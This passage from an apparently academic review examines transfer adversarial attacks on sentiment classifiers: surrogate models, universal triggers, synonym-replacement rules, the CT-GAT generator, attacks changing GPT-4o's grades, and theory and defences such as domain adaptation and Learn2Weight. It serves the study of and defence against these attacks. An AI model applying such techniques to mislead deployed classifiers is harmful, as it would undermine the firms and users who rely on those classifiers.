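Phrases crafted on a classifier trained on one dataset had a smaller effect on a classifier trained on another. Phrases crafted on the SST classifier lowered an IMDB classifier's accuracy by 29 points on positive reviews and 18 on negative ones. Phrases crafted on the IMDB classifier lowered the SST classifier's accuracy by 34 and 30 points, roughly half the 62- and 74-point drops caused by eight-word phrases crafted on the SST classifier itself.

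The transfer test has no random control, but the direct attack has something close to one. Song and colleagues drew 256 random phrases from the generator and kept whichever lowered the SST classifier's accuracy most. The best eight-word phrases lowered it by 46 percentage points on positive sentences and 43 on negative ones, more than the phrases transferred from the IMDB classifier did. Someone able to try random phrases on the victim could therefore do better than someone with a surrogate from another dataset, although measuring the victim's accuracy for each of 256 phrases would take many thousands of queries. They do not report the average effect of a random phrase, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy loss in the transfer test comes simply from putting irrelevant words in front of a review.

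In both studies, the IMDB classifier lost less accuracy than the classifiers of short extracts. Reviewers usually state their verdict several times in a full review, and an eight-word phrase is a small part of the text. Results from attacks developed on single sentences may therefore overstate the risk to a system that processes long reviews.

Triggers are also fairly easy to spot. Human raters judged 44% of the texts from this attack to be natural, compared with 83% of real texts. An operator might also notice that dozens of reviews begin with the same odd phrase.

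### What helps an attack carry over

These experiments change the training data but cannot show which other features of a surrogate matter. Yuan and colleagues examined those features with 63 models and two datasets, one of film-review sentences and one of news stories sorted by topic. The surrogate and victim were always trained on the same dataset, so the study does not test transfer between domains, and its success rates are probably higher than a cross-domain attacker could expect.

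The researchers first measured how often an attack transfers between two copies of a model that differ only in their random starting values. They then changed one feature of the model at a time and measured the drop in the transfer rate. Changing the tokenization, which is how a model splits text into words, word fragments or characters, caused the largest drop. On film reviews, with a synonym-swapping attack called PWWS, it lowered the rate by 28.5 points, compared with 14.5 for a different architecture, 11.4 for different word embeddings and 4.5 for a different number of layers. A second attack, which uses a genetic algorithm to search through combinations of swaps, gave the same order but much smaller drops of 1 to 5 points.

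Pretrained models resisted transfer better than others. On news stories, texts crafted against an LSTM misled other LSTMs 44.8% of the time, but models from the BERT family only 19.0% of the time. Texts crafted against BERT models misled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT models are more resistant because they have learned from far more text and because they base their output on more of the words, so changing a few has less effect. Within the BERT family, models with more pretraining were harder to mislead.

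This helps in interpreting the other experiments. Datta attacked word-level LSTMs, which are relatively vulnerable. Guzmán and Yaacoub attacked versions of RoBERTa, which are more resistant, but their surrogates were also versions of RoBERTa, with the same tokenization and much of the same pretraining. A different type of surrogate might have been less effective.

Pretraining does not always protect a classifier, though. When Song and colleagues tested triggers from an LSTM on a BERT classifier trained on the same sentences, its accuracy fell by 14 points on positive sentences and by 51 on negative ones.

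An attacker can partly compensate for not knowing the victim model's design by crafting the text on several surrogates. Yuan and colleagues averaged the outputs of a few varied models and edited each text until the averaged prediction flipped. These texts transferred to other models better than texts crafted on a single surrogate, but using more than six surrogates added little.

They then reduced the attack to a list of word replacements. For every text in the training set, their program replaced each word with each of its synonyms and recorded how far the combined models' score for the correct label fell. They ranked the replacements by the average drop. To attack a new text, the program applies the highest-ranked replacements until it has changed 30% of the words, without any queries or further use of a model.

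On film reviews, these rules misled the 63 models in 87.7% of cases, compared with 92.0% for PWWS, which used about 98 queries per text. Against the BERT family, the rules succeeded in 58.3% of cases. Yuan and colleagues also built a list without a surrogate, by counting how often each word occurs with each label in the training set. That list still succeeded in 79.0% of cases overall and 45.1% against the BERT family.

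The attacker in this test has the victim's training set, and the rules depend on that dataset's peculiarities. One rule replaces "toilet" with "bathroom" in negative reviews. In this dataset "toilet" tends to occur with the negative label and "bathroom" with the positive one, so the models learned a difference that has nothing to do with opinion. The same correlation would probably not appear in tweets or book reviews. Replacing "average" with "mediocre", which lowers the score of a positive review, would be more likely to work in another domain because "mediocre" is less favourable. But a reader might agree with the new label for the same reason, so among rules of this kind, the replacements that transfer best may also be the least adversarial.

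### Attacks that learn from earlier attacks

In *CT-GAT*, Lv, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a text generator to produce attacks without a surrogate for the victim's task. They used a public collection of successful attacks on hate speech and sentiment classifiers, which pairs each original text with an edited version that misled BERT, RoBERTa or a similar model called XLNet. By training to produce the edited version from the original, the generator learned techniques from many attacks, such as splitting words, substituting look-alike characters and swapping synonyms. It can produce any number of edited versions of a new text.

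Lv and colleagues tested the generator against BERT classifiers trained on ten other datasets. Two of these, Amazon-LB and CGFake, contain product reviews, but they list both under disinformation, so the results do not directly concern sentiment. The attack succeeded on 56.2% of Amazon-LB texts, averaging 55 queries per success, and on 99.2% of CGFake texts, averaging about 6. When only the victim's label was visible, TextFooler succeeded on 9.0% of Amazon-LB texts with 740 queries.

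Many of the edits are easy to see. In one successful example, five of the eight words in a favourable Amazon review contain accented or otherwise altered letters. A person can still read it, but a program that strips accents would restore much of the original. A version of the generator trained only on whole-word changes succeeded on 19.5% of Amazon-LB texts and 69.3% of CGFake texts. Lv and colleagues had people check whether edited texts kept their meaning for hate speech and sensitive information, but not for reviews.

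They describe the method as needing no access to the victim, but this is true only of how it produces the edited versions. The success rates come from submitting one version after another until the victim errs, which requires the attacker to see its labels. If every version had the same chance of success, an average of 6.4 attempts on CGFake would mean that about one in six versions works. Texts differ in difficulty, so the true success rate for a first attempt could be higher, but an attacker who submitted one version and saw no output would probably fall well short of 99%.

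It is also doubtful that the generator gains much from other tasks. In a separate test on abusive language, Lv and colleagues trained the word-only version first on attacks against abuse detectors, then added attacks against sentiment classifiers. The addition raised success rates on three datasets by 1.0, 3.3 and 5.2 percentage points, from between 46.8% and 94.8%, so most of the effect came from attacks on the same task. Guzmán and Yaacoub likewise found that a surrogate for another task transferred poorly.

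They also found that models trained on different abuse datasets relied on many of the same words, though by no means all, which supports the basic idea behind transfer. They removed each word of a text in turn to list the 20% that most affected each model's output, then compared the lists between models. The number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one was between 0.27 and 0.52, compared with 0.125 for words picked at random.

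In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues tested the CT-GAT generator against two classifiers that sort film-review sentences into five grades, from very negative to very positive. It succeeded on 42.3% and 37.3% of texts, with averages of 26 and 39 queries respectively. Some of the generator's training data came from the same treebank as these sentences, so this does not test the generator on an unfamiliar domain.

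Their own method still needs feedback from the victim, but less of it. They assume that the attacker has 50 texts of the kind the victim receives, and they submit these to the victim for labels. They group the texts by content and label, train a surrogate to recognise the groups, and use the surrogate to craft the attack. With one attempt per text, they changed the grade given by GPT-4o in 32.0% of cases and by GPT-4.1 in 50.8%. With five attempts, the figures were 56.1% and 80.7%.

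Any change of grade counts as a success here, including one from "positive" to "very positive", which would rarely matter to a firm that only wants to find complaints. The victim's answers mattered to the result. When Wang and colleagues used the language model Claude as the surrogate instead, success against the GPT models fell by about 23 points on average.

*Transfer2Attack* (2020) also combines outside data with feedback from the victim model. It uses information from another domain about which words influence a model to reduce, but not eliminate, queries to the victim.

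### Comparison with images

Guzmán and Yaacoub took the idea of cross-domain attacks from research on images, where reported success rates are much higher. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to add a faint pattern to any picture. Patterns learned from paintings or comics changed some classifiers' labels for photographs about 99% of the time.

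In that result, only the generator's training pictures came from another domain. The surrogate was trained on ImageNet, the same collection of photographs as the victims. Naseer and colleagues also tried a surrogate trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. With the same limit on the strength of the pattern, success fell to between 21% and 48%, depending on the victim and the generator's training pictures. Random noise within that limit changed 17% to 24% of the labels. When the generator was also trained on X-rays, the attack beat noise by 17 percentage points on one victim and by less than 4 on the other two.

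Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, found the same overlap in later attacks that try to produce one particular wrong label. The attackers were supposed to know nothing of the victim's training data, but their surrogates had learned from it. Gonçalves and colleagues removed this "data leakage" by training only on ImageNet and then attacking classifiers of bird species, aircraft and cars. Two earlier methods succeeded in less than 2% of cases, and their own in about 5% to 21%. These rates are not comparable with those for sentiment, because producing a chosen label out of a hundred or more is much harder than producing any error, while with two labels every error produces the label the attacker wants.

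The pretrained models in the text experiments create a weaker kind of overlap, because the surrogate and victim were pretrained on much of the same general text. Real attackers have this advantage too, since anyone can download RoBERTa. Training both models on the same labelled reviews is a larger concession to the attacker.

Even without leakage, the image results would be a poor guide to attacks on text. An image attack can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, and together these changes can alter the label. A text has perhaps a hundred words, and readers can see each replacement. One faint pattern can also work on almost any picture, because different pictures share edges and textures. The closest equivalent in text is a universal trigger, which is visible to readers. Pixels also have the same range of values in every picture, whereas a text surrogate's training data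 may lack the words that matter most in the victim's domain.

### The text experiments compared

The last column of the table gives the share of its correct labels that the victim lost, which puts accuracy results and attack success rates on roughly the same scale. For the triggers, this share is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, divided by the accuracy before the attack. Losses above 50% occur only where the attacker had the victim's training data or could see its labels. The effect of random edits has not been subtracted from any of the figures.

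| Study | What the attacker's model learned from | Text that the attacker edited | Queries to the victim | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta | Another Amazon category | Reviews from that category | None | 43% on average, from editing alone |
| Guzmán and Yaacoub | IMDB reviews | Rotten Tomatoes extracts | None | 24–31% |
| Guzmán and Yaacoub | Rotten Tomatoes extracts | IMDB reviews | None | 7–14% |
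| Guzmán and Yaacoub | Tweets labelled for sentiment | Rotten Tomatoes extracts | None | 10–17% |
| Guzmán and Yaacoub | Tweets labelled for irony | Rotten Tomatoes extracts | None | 7–9% |
| Song and colleagues | SST sentences | IMDB reviews | None | 20–32% |
| Song and colleagues | IMDB reviews | SST sentences | None | 36–38% |
| Yuan and colleagues, replacement rules | The victim's training set | Film-review sentences | None | 88% overall, 58% for the BERT family |
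| Lv and colleagues | Attacks on hate-speech and sentiment classifiers | Amazon-LB reviews | About 55 per success | 56% |
| Lv and colleagues | Attacks on hate-speech and sentiment classifiers | CGFake reviews | About 6 per success | 99% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 texts labelled by the victim | Film-review sentences | 50 in advance, then 1 per text | 32% for GPT-4o, 51% for GPT-4.1 |

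## What theory says about when an attack carries over

Datta explains the success of the similar-domain attack with a result from domain adaptation that puts an upper bound on how much a classifier's error can rise on unfamiliar text. A second body of theory, mostly from research on images, fits the experiments better. It concerns whether the surrogate and the victim respond to the same edits.

### A limit on error in a new domain

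Suppose a classifier h learns from one domain (the old one) and then receives text from another (the new one). Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½ · d(old, new) + λ

Each error is the share of texts that h mislabels. The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of errors on the two domains that any classifier of the same type as h can achieve. If λ is large, no single classifier of that type is accurate on both domains. The full theorem also has a term for estimating d from a finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.

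The divergence, d, depends on how often classifiers disagree with each other. Two classifiers might give different labels to 5% of book reviews and 30% of magazine reviews, a gap of 25 percentage points. Other pairs will have larger or smaller gaps, and d is twice the largest gap that any pair can produce:

d(old, new) = 2 · sup |P_old(h ≠ h′) − P_new(h ≠ h′)|

Here P is the share of texts on which the classifiers h and h′ disagree, and "sup" means the largest value over all pairs. When the gap is large, two classifiers can look equally good on the old domain and still behave very differently on the new one. The ½ in the bound only cancels the 2 in this definition. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) leave out both factors in *Transferable Adversarial Training*, and Datta follows them.

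The proof compares h with the best joint classifier. On the new domain, h can err only where the joint classifier errs or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree there exceeds the rate on the old domain by at most the largest gap. On the old domain, they can disagree only where one of them errs. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The divergence can be estimated without labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, since the better it does, the further apart they are. They tried this on Amazon reviews, with apparel as the new domain, and found that sentiment classifiers trained on categories more distant from apparel made more errors. They treated λ as negligible, because a classifier that gives positive weight to every word of praise should do well on any product. But for books and DVDs the estimated distance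 alone was well above 0.5, which as an error rate would be worse than guessing. So they use the bound to show how error varies with distance and the amount of data, not to predict how large the error will be.

### The bound applied to the Amazon attack

Datta's book classifier had an error of 0.120 on book reviews and 0.605 on edited magazine reviews. If the edited reviews count as the new domain, the bound requires

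½ · d + λ ≥ 0.605 − 0.120 = 0.485

For unedited magazine reviews, where the error was 0.255, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.135. Both this figure and the 0.485 for edited reviews are minimums, so the true sum may already have been above 0.485 before editing. The difference between them therefore does not show that editing raised the sum by 0.350.

The actual error can be lower than an upper bound allows. Suppose "subscription" appears in 2% of book reviews and 60% of magazine reviews. Two classifiers that are identical except that one treats the word as decisive praise and the other as decisive criticism would disagree on 2% of the book reviews and 60% of the magazine reviews. The largest gap in disagreement rates between the two domains is therefore at least 58 points. Yet a victim classifier that ignores the word could still label both kinds of review equally well.

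The bound also does not involve a surrogate. It would still hold if random edits had produced the error of 0.605, so it cannot show whether the attacker's choice of edits mattered.

Datta nevertheless concludes from it that the attack succeeds because of domain-variant features, meaning patterns in the text that differ between domains. The bound does not support this, because the divergence is a single number for two whole collections of text and does not indicate which features produced it. Some of the 0.485 may also come from λ. Ben-David and colleagues had reason to neglect λ for ordinary reviews, but after an edit such as changing "very good" to "awfully okay", the original label may no longer be right, in which case even the best joint classifier would make mistakes.

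Datta adds that the edits must have changed features unrelated to the label, because the surrogate had labelled every review correctly beforehand. But that filter only determines which reviews are attacked. The program then picks replacement words to raise the surrogate's loss, which favours changes that affect the label, such as "clever" to "sane".

The same-domain attack is further evidence against Datta's explanation, since editing lowered the book classifier's accuracy about as much without a change of product. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Datta's other claim, that attacks are stronger between more similar domains. Similar domains start with a smaller divergence, so the bound allows less error on their unedited text. Editing could still push the text far from the victim's domain, but that would leave the effect of the edits unexplained.

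The book classifier lost accuracy on unedited magazine reviews because the two domains differ. The further loss from editing depends on whether edits chosen using the surrogate also affect the victim.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work this out for small changes. The attacker moves an input a distance ε along the gradient of the surrogate's loss. If the change is small enough that the victim's loss rises roughly in a straight line, the increase is

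Δ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the size of the victim's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker with full access would follow the victim's own gradient and achieve ε · ‖g‖. So cos θ, the gradient alignment, is the fraction of the full-access effect that carries over. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and if it is negative the attack makes the victim more accurate. The size of the victim's gradient does not depend on the surrogate, which is why some victims are easier to mislead whatever the attacker uses.

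Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They trained the victims on 5,900 images and the surrogates on another 5,900, and did not query the victims. The better aligned a surrogate and its victim were, the closer the transfer attack came to the full-access one. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the images worked about as well.

A second test, on Android malware detectors, supported the main findings. It is closer to text because the detectors represent each app by which features it has, much as a simple sentiment classifier represents a review by the words it contains. The attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but could not remove any. But in both tests, the surrogate's data came from the same distribution as the victim's.

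Demontis and colleagues found that surrogates kept simpler during training usually worked better, because their gradients varied less from one training set to another. Logistic regression, the simplest surrogate in Datta's experiment, was the least effective. The two findings do not conflict, because Demontis and colleagues compared complexity only between versions of the same algorithm.

### Why two models would respond to the same edits

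*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that attacks transfer because different models learn the same fragile patterns. The paper defines a feature f as any function that turns an input x into a number. With the labels y coded as +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a classifier also learns useful features that are not robust, which an attacker can exploit.

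To show that such features carry real information, they gave each picture in a standard ten-class collection a random wrong label and altered the picture almost imperceptibly until a classifier assigned it that label. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with those labels. To a person, the whole training set would have looked mislabelled, but the new classifier was right on 63.3% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 95.3% after normal training. They also trained five network designs on a variant with systematically chosen wrong labels. The designs that learned more from the altered pictures were also misled more often by attacks made against the original classifier.

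Yuan and colleagues' rule replacing "toilet" with "bathroom" exploits a textual feature of this kind. But Ilyas and colleagues argue only that models trained on samples from the same distribution will share non-robust features. Across domains, their argument covers only features that predict the label in both. Attacks should therefore carry over less well between domains than within one, as Song and colleagues found with their triggers.

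Later experiments on images complicate this account. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), attacks crafted on a classifier trained to resist small changes transfer better than attacks crafted on an ordinary one, which suggests that shared robust features matter too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features are useful only to models trained in the same general way, and that attacks transfer poorly between models trained in different ways, such as on labels and on filling in missing parts of pictures. BERT is also first trained to fill in missing words. This might help explain why attacks crafted on LSTMs transferred poorly to it, although a BERT sentiment classifier is then trained on labels.

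Gradient alignment has more direct support. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on the probability that an attack transfers. Unlike Ben-David's upper bound, it can guarantee the attacker some success. The guarantee weakens in proportion to √(2 − 2S), where S is the lowest alignment between the two models' gradients on any input. A single input with poorly aligned gradients can therefore make the guarantee useless, even if the gradients align well on all the others.

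Zhang and colleagues also tested four ways of altering the surrogate's training data, such as blending two pictures into one. All four made the surrogate's gradients less similar to the victim's, and attacks transferred less well. Stronger alterations generally reduced the similarity further. This is the closest any test of gradient alignment comes to the cross-domain case, but blending photographs is very different from changing domains. They also cite a large study in realistic settings, which found that the properties of a surrogate interact so chaotically that an attacker can find a good one only by trial and error.

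Alignment can also change during an attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that the gradients of the surrogate and the victim may grow further apart as the attack takes more steps. Alignment measured on the original text might therefore overstate how well a long series of word swaps will transfer. *S4ST* (2024) found that alignment measured on the altered images reliably predicted success for image attacks that aim at a specific wrong label.

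### A worked example with two word swaps

In an invented example, a book classifier gives a review a score of +1.0 and labels anything above zero positive. The attacker can make one word swap without attracting notice. Swap A replaces "excellent" with "superb", and swap B replaces "reliable" with "dependable". The attacker's surrogate, trained on electronics reviews, also scores the review +1.0. Both models are linear, so each swap lowers a given model's score by a fixed amount.

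| Swap | Fall in the electronics surrogate | Fall in a DVD surrogate | Average of the two surrogates | Fall in the book classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "excellent" to "superb" | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.2 |
| B: "reliable" to "dependable" | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

With the electronics surrogate alone, the attacker picks B, because 1.6 is more than 1.4. The surrogate's score drops to −0.6, but the book classifier's drops only to +0.9, so the label stays positive. People who review electronics care whether a product is reliable, so the surrogate learned to give that word a lot of weight, while the book classifier did not. If the attacker adds the DVD surrogate and averages the two, A has the higher value, 1.35 compared with 0.90, so the attacker picks A. The book classifier's score then falls to −0.2 and the attack succeeds.

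Averaging helps because it preserves effects the surrogates share and dilutes effects that only one of them has. This works only if the surrogates differ. If the attacker had added a camera surrogate with falls of 1.3 for A and 1.7 for B, the averages would have been 1.35 and 1.65, and the attacker would still have chosen B. The DVD surrogate alone would have been enough, so the ensemble is mainly useful to an attacker who does not know which domain is closest to the victim's.

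*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses a thought experiment to describe an extreme case in which two models learn from entirely separate sets of features. An attack tailored to one will not affect the other, but an attack on a third model that uses all the features should still transfer to both. An ensemble of models trained on several domains comes closer to that third model, but it cannot help an attacker find a word that none of its members learned to use.

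The example also shows that overall alignment can mislead when the attacker changes only a few words. If the falls in the table are treated as gradients, the electronics surrogate has an alignment of 0.72 with the book classifier. Yet the swap that works best on the surrogate caused a fall of only 0.1 out of a possible 1.2, or 8%, on the book classifier. Alignment, which is a cosine, applies when an attacker can spread a small change over every feature. Demontis and colleagues show that an attacker with a limit on the total amount of change should instead concentrate it where the surrogate's gradient is largest, and a single word swap is much like that. Transfer in text therefore depends on whether the surrogate's most influential words also influence the victim. Lv and colleagues measured something similar by comparing the most influential words of different abuse detectors.

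Making both swaps would have lowered the book classifier's score to −0.3, so the attack would have worked without a second surrogate. But an attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate errs, as Datta's program does, would have stopped after B. This is why Demontis and colleagues prefer attacks that make the surrogate err as confidently as possible over attacks that make the smallest sufficient change. On text, such attacks require more edits, which a reader is more likely to notice.

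Like the DVD surrogate, a surrogate from a similar domain helps because it is more likely to rank the victim's important words highly. If so, greater similarity should increase the accuracy lost to editing and reduce the accuracy lost to domain shift, so after-attack accuracy, which combines the two, could rise or fall. A direct test would measure how much each surrogate's most influential words overlap with the victim's, then check whether that overlap predicts the editing effect better than Datta's measure of shared vocabulary does.

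## How domain adaptation and defences change the risk

Domain adaptation methods use a domain with plenty of labels to train a classifier for one with few or none. For example, a bookshop that starts selling prams usually needs to classify pram reviews before anyone has labelled many of them. Adaptation changes which words the classifier relies on, so it may also change which of an attacker's edits work.

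### Two ways to adapt a classifier

The most common way to adapt a classifier to a new domain is fine-tuning, in which a firm downloads a model that someone else trained on a large body of text and trains it further on whatever labelled reviews the firm has. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 45,688 text classifiers from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and traced 29,148 chains in which one model was fine-tuned from another.

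Fine-tuning reduces domain shift but does not remove it. Ryu and Lee (2020) say in *Knowledge Distillation for BERT Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that BERT handles unfamiliar domains much better than earlier models but still loses accuracy on them.

The other way is to train domain-invariant features, so that the classifier relies on patterns that mean the same thing in both domains. *Domain-Invariant Feature Distillation for Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2019) illustrates this with a restaurant review, "The fried rice is amazing here", and a tweet, "Surprisingly, Britney Spears is amazing". "Amazing" signals praise in both, while "fried rice" only helps identify the domain.

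The training needs labelled restaurant reviews and unlabelled tweets. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, the features. A sentiment classifier learns from the features of the labelled reviews, while a second classifier, the domain discriminator, learns to tell from the features whether a text is a review or a tweet. The encoder then trains to help the sentiment classifier and confuse the discriminator. Leaving out an extra task that this particular method adds, the encoder minimises

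L = L_sentiment + λ · L_swapped

Here L_sentiment is the sentiment classifier's loss on the labelled reviews, and L_swapped is the discriminator's loss when the two domain labels are swapped. λ sets the balance between them and is unrelated to the λ in Ben-David's bound. The encoder and discriminator train in turns. If the discriminator ends up doing no better than chance, the features no longer reveal the domain, and the sentiment classifier is more likely to work on tweets.

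DANN, a well-known method of this type, has had mixed results on reviews. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Transferable Adversarial Training in 2019, compared methods on all 12 transfers between Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. A standard classifier with no adaptation averaged 76.0% accuracy on the new category, and DANN averaged 76.3% using the same word counts. Another method, mSDA, reached 82.3% by learning features that remain useful when words are missing. Running DANN on those features gave 81.3%, slightly less than mSDA alone.

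### Fewer errors from shift, more resemblance to the surrogate

Successful domain adaptation weakens one part of Datta's attack. If the bookshop's classifier has learned to handle pram reviews, an attacker who submits one no longer benefits from its unfamiliarity. Adaptation helps only with the categories the firm has adapted the classifier to, so magazine reviews might confuse it as much as before.

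But adaptation may also make the attacker's surrogate more like the victim's model. Suppose the bookshop starts from RoBERTa, fine-tunes it on a public set of labelled book reviews, and adapts it with unlabelled pram reviews. The attacker can download the same RoBERTa and book reviews and train a surrogate on them. The attack would look cross-domain because the surrogate wasn't trained on pram reviews, but it would share most of the victim's labelled training data.

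Domain-invariant features could make transfer attacks more likely to succeed. In the previous section's worked example, the first attack failed because the book classifier gave little weight to "reliable". If a classifier relies on words that signal praise in every domain, such as "excellent", almost any surrogate will have learned them too. On the other hand, unusual training could make the victim respond differently from an ordinary surrogate, as happened with images when researchers altered a surrogate's training data. It is unclear in advance which effect would be larger.

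Researchers have repeatedly measured how much domain adaptation reduces errors from domain shift. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of an adapted sentiment classifier against transfer attacks, so any estimate of how greater resemblance affects these attacks has to come from related work.

The closest evidence on text comes from Qin and colleagues' Hugging Face study. They ran six attacks on 20 of the models, and the average success rate was 52.7%. Fine-tuning a BERT model raised the success rate by 12.6% on average, while fine-tuning Electra, a related model, tended to lower it. Qin and colleagues also report that 71.3% of the samples that succeeded against a model also worked against its fine-tuned version.

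That would be a high rate of transfer if the same edited texts worked on both models. It is less impressive if it only means that new attacks on the same original texts succeeded again, since more than half of all attacks succeeded anyway. Either way, the comparison is between a model and another derived from it, whereas an attacker's surrogate and a firm's classifier are more like two models fine-tuned separately from the same base model.

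Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, attacked classifiers built on public models. Their attacker sends the victim a limited number of queries, trains a second model to predict how much each word matters, and then edits any number of texts without further queries. Against a film-review classifier built on GloVe, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average. Because earlier attacks on other models had done worse, Pal and Tople conclude that building on a public model makes a classifier easier to attack. But their attack was also new, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the public model. Datta's experiment also leaves that effect unclear, since the surrogate and the victim both started from GloVe.

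The risk from sharing an encoder is better established for images. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports successful attacks through 14 public encoders by an attacker who knew neither the encoder's training data nor the victim's. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) includes among its standard threats an attacker who uses the public encoder and an unrelated dataset to attack models others have built on that encoder.

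### Transfer between adapted image models

Zhang, Zhou and Zhang (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether attacks transfer between adapted models, using photographs of office objects. They trained one model with each of three adaptation methods: DANN, its successor CDAN, and DAN, which shrinks a statistical distance between the two domains instead of using a discriminator. They then attacked each model with adversarial photographs crafted on that model and on the other two.

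| Victim | Accuracy before the attack | Pictures crafted on the victim itself | Crafted on the other two models | Share of the full-access drop that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN | 87.7% | 39.1% | 39.4% (DANN), 44.4% (DAN) | 99%, 89% |
| DANN | 84.1% | 34.8% | 35.2% (CDAN), 38.8% (DAN) | 99%, 92% |
| DAN | 81.9% | 41.2% | 47.3% (CDAN), 47.6% (DANN) | 85%, 84% |

Attacks transferred between CDAN and DANN with almost no loss of effect. Even the least effective surrogate produced 84% of the full-access drop. This is consistent with the concern about resemblance, but it does not show that adaptation caused the transfer, because all three models were trained on the same images and Zhang and colleagues included neither an unadapted model nor a random-noise control.

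A cleaner test would train one sentiment classifier with adaptation and another without, attack both with the same edited reviews, and compare how much accuracy each loses. If the adapted classifier loses more, adaptation has made it easier to attack.

When a surrogate is almost a copy of the victim, the risk depends on how well the victim withstands a full-access attack. Domain-adapted image models withstand these attacks very badly. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Desale, Mishra and Sinha, 2026) reports that barely visible changes to the images lowered DANN's average accuracy from 57.8% to 1.4% on one dataset and from 81.4% to 11.9% on another.

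The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data. Lo and Patel (2022) point out in *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that this method needs true labels, which the new domain lacks. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) say in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* that ordinary adversarial training has little effect on adapted models.

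Desale and colleagues' results look more encouraging. In one comparison, they used a DANN model to predict labels for the new domain, then used those labels for adversarial training. On the first collection, accuracy under attack rose from 1.4% to 40.3%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 57.8% to 52.9%. These results may be compatible with the findings of Huang and colleagues, who blame the entanglement of adaptation and adversarial training and propose a remedy that separates them. *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) avoids the label problem differently, by starting from an encoder that already resists attacks.

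The numbers from these image results don't apply to reviews, but the results suggest that adaptation alone offers no protection against a well-informed attacker, and that a firm wanting protection has to train for it separately.

### Adversarial examples that help adaptation

Transferable Adversarial Training is meant to improve domain adaptation, not to defend against transfer attacks as its name might suggest. Liu and colleagues start from the problem that methods such as DANN can destroy information about the labels when they make two domains look alike, which raises the joint error in Ben-David's bound. In a test on images, the best joint classifier made noticeably more errors with DANN's features than with the original ones.

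Their method therefore leaves the features alone and retrains only the classifier. It takes the features of a labelled review, f, and changes them over about ten small steps:

fₖ₊₁ = fₖ + β∇ℓ_d + β∇ℓ_c − γ∇ℓ₂

The ℓ_d term moves the features in the direction that most confuses a domain discriminator, so a book review's features move towards those of an electronics review. The ℓ_c term moves them towards a sentiment error, and the ℓ₂ term keeps them close to their starting values. β and γ set the sizes of these effects. For unlabelled reviews from the new domain, the method drops ℓ_c because they have no correct label to move away from.

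The classifier then learns to give the changed book reviews their original labels, and to give each electronics review the same output before and after the change. The changed examples fill the gap between the two domains. On the Amazon reviews, average accuracy on the new category rose to 86.3%, compared with 81.3% for DANN, both using mSDA features.

All of these figures are for unedited reviews. The method changes features rather than words, and there may be no English sentence with the altered features. A real attacker can only submit sentences, and chooses words to reverse the label rather than to make a book review look like an electronics review. Training on the altered examples may still help against an attacker, because it moves the classifier's decision boundary away from the data, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

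*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) proposes adversarial examples "exclusively as a means of regularizing", that is, to stop a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. A firm that reads "adversarial training" in a model's description should therefore check whether anyone measured the model's accuracy under attack.

### How Learn2Weight works

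Datta proposed both the similar-domain attack and a defence against it, Learn2Weight. The defender does not know which domain the attacker will use, so Datta prepares for many domains and adjusts the classifier to each text as it arrives.

The defender first makes synthetic domains by editing its own labelled reviews. For a magazine classifier, a program applies FGSM to the magazine reviews, starting at a high perturbation rate of 0.9, and measures how much the classifier's error rises. If the error rises by more than 0.1, the program lowers the rate by 0.05 and repeats the process. The goal is to produce ten different edited versions of the dataset.

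The defender next trains a separate copy of the classifier on each synthetic domain. Subtracting the original classifier's weights, θ, from a copy's weights gives the change, Δθ, that would suit the classifier to that domain. A second network, h, then learns to predict Δθ from the text alone. When a new text x arrives, the system predicts a change and classifies the text with the altered weights:

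label = f(θ + h(x); x)

The limit of 0.1 is hard to interpret. By Datta's definition of transfer loss, none of the real attack categories would meet it, and neither would edits as damaging as those in the same-domain attack. Either the synthetic domains were much milder than the attack, or the program used the same unexplained measure as the reported transfer losses.

### What the defence repaired

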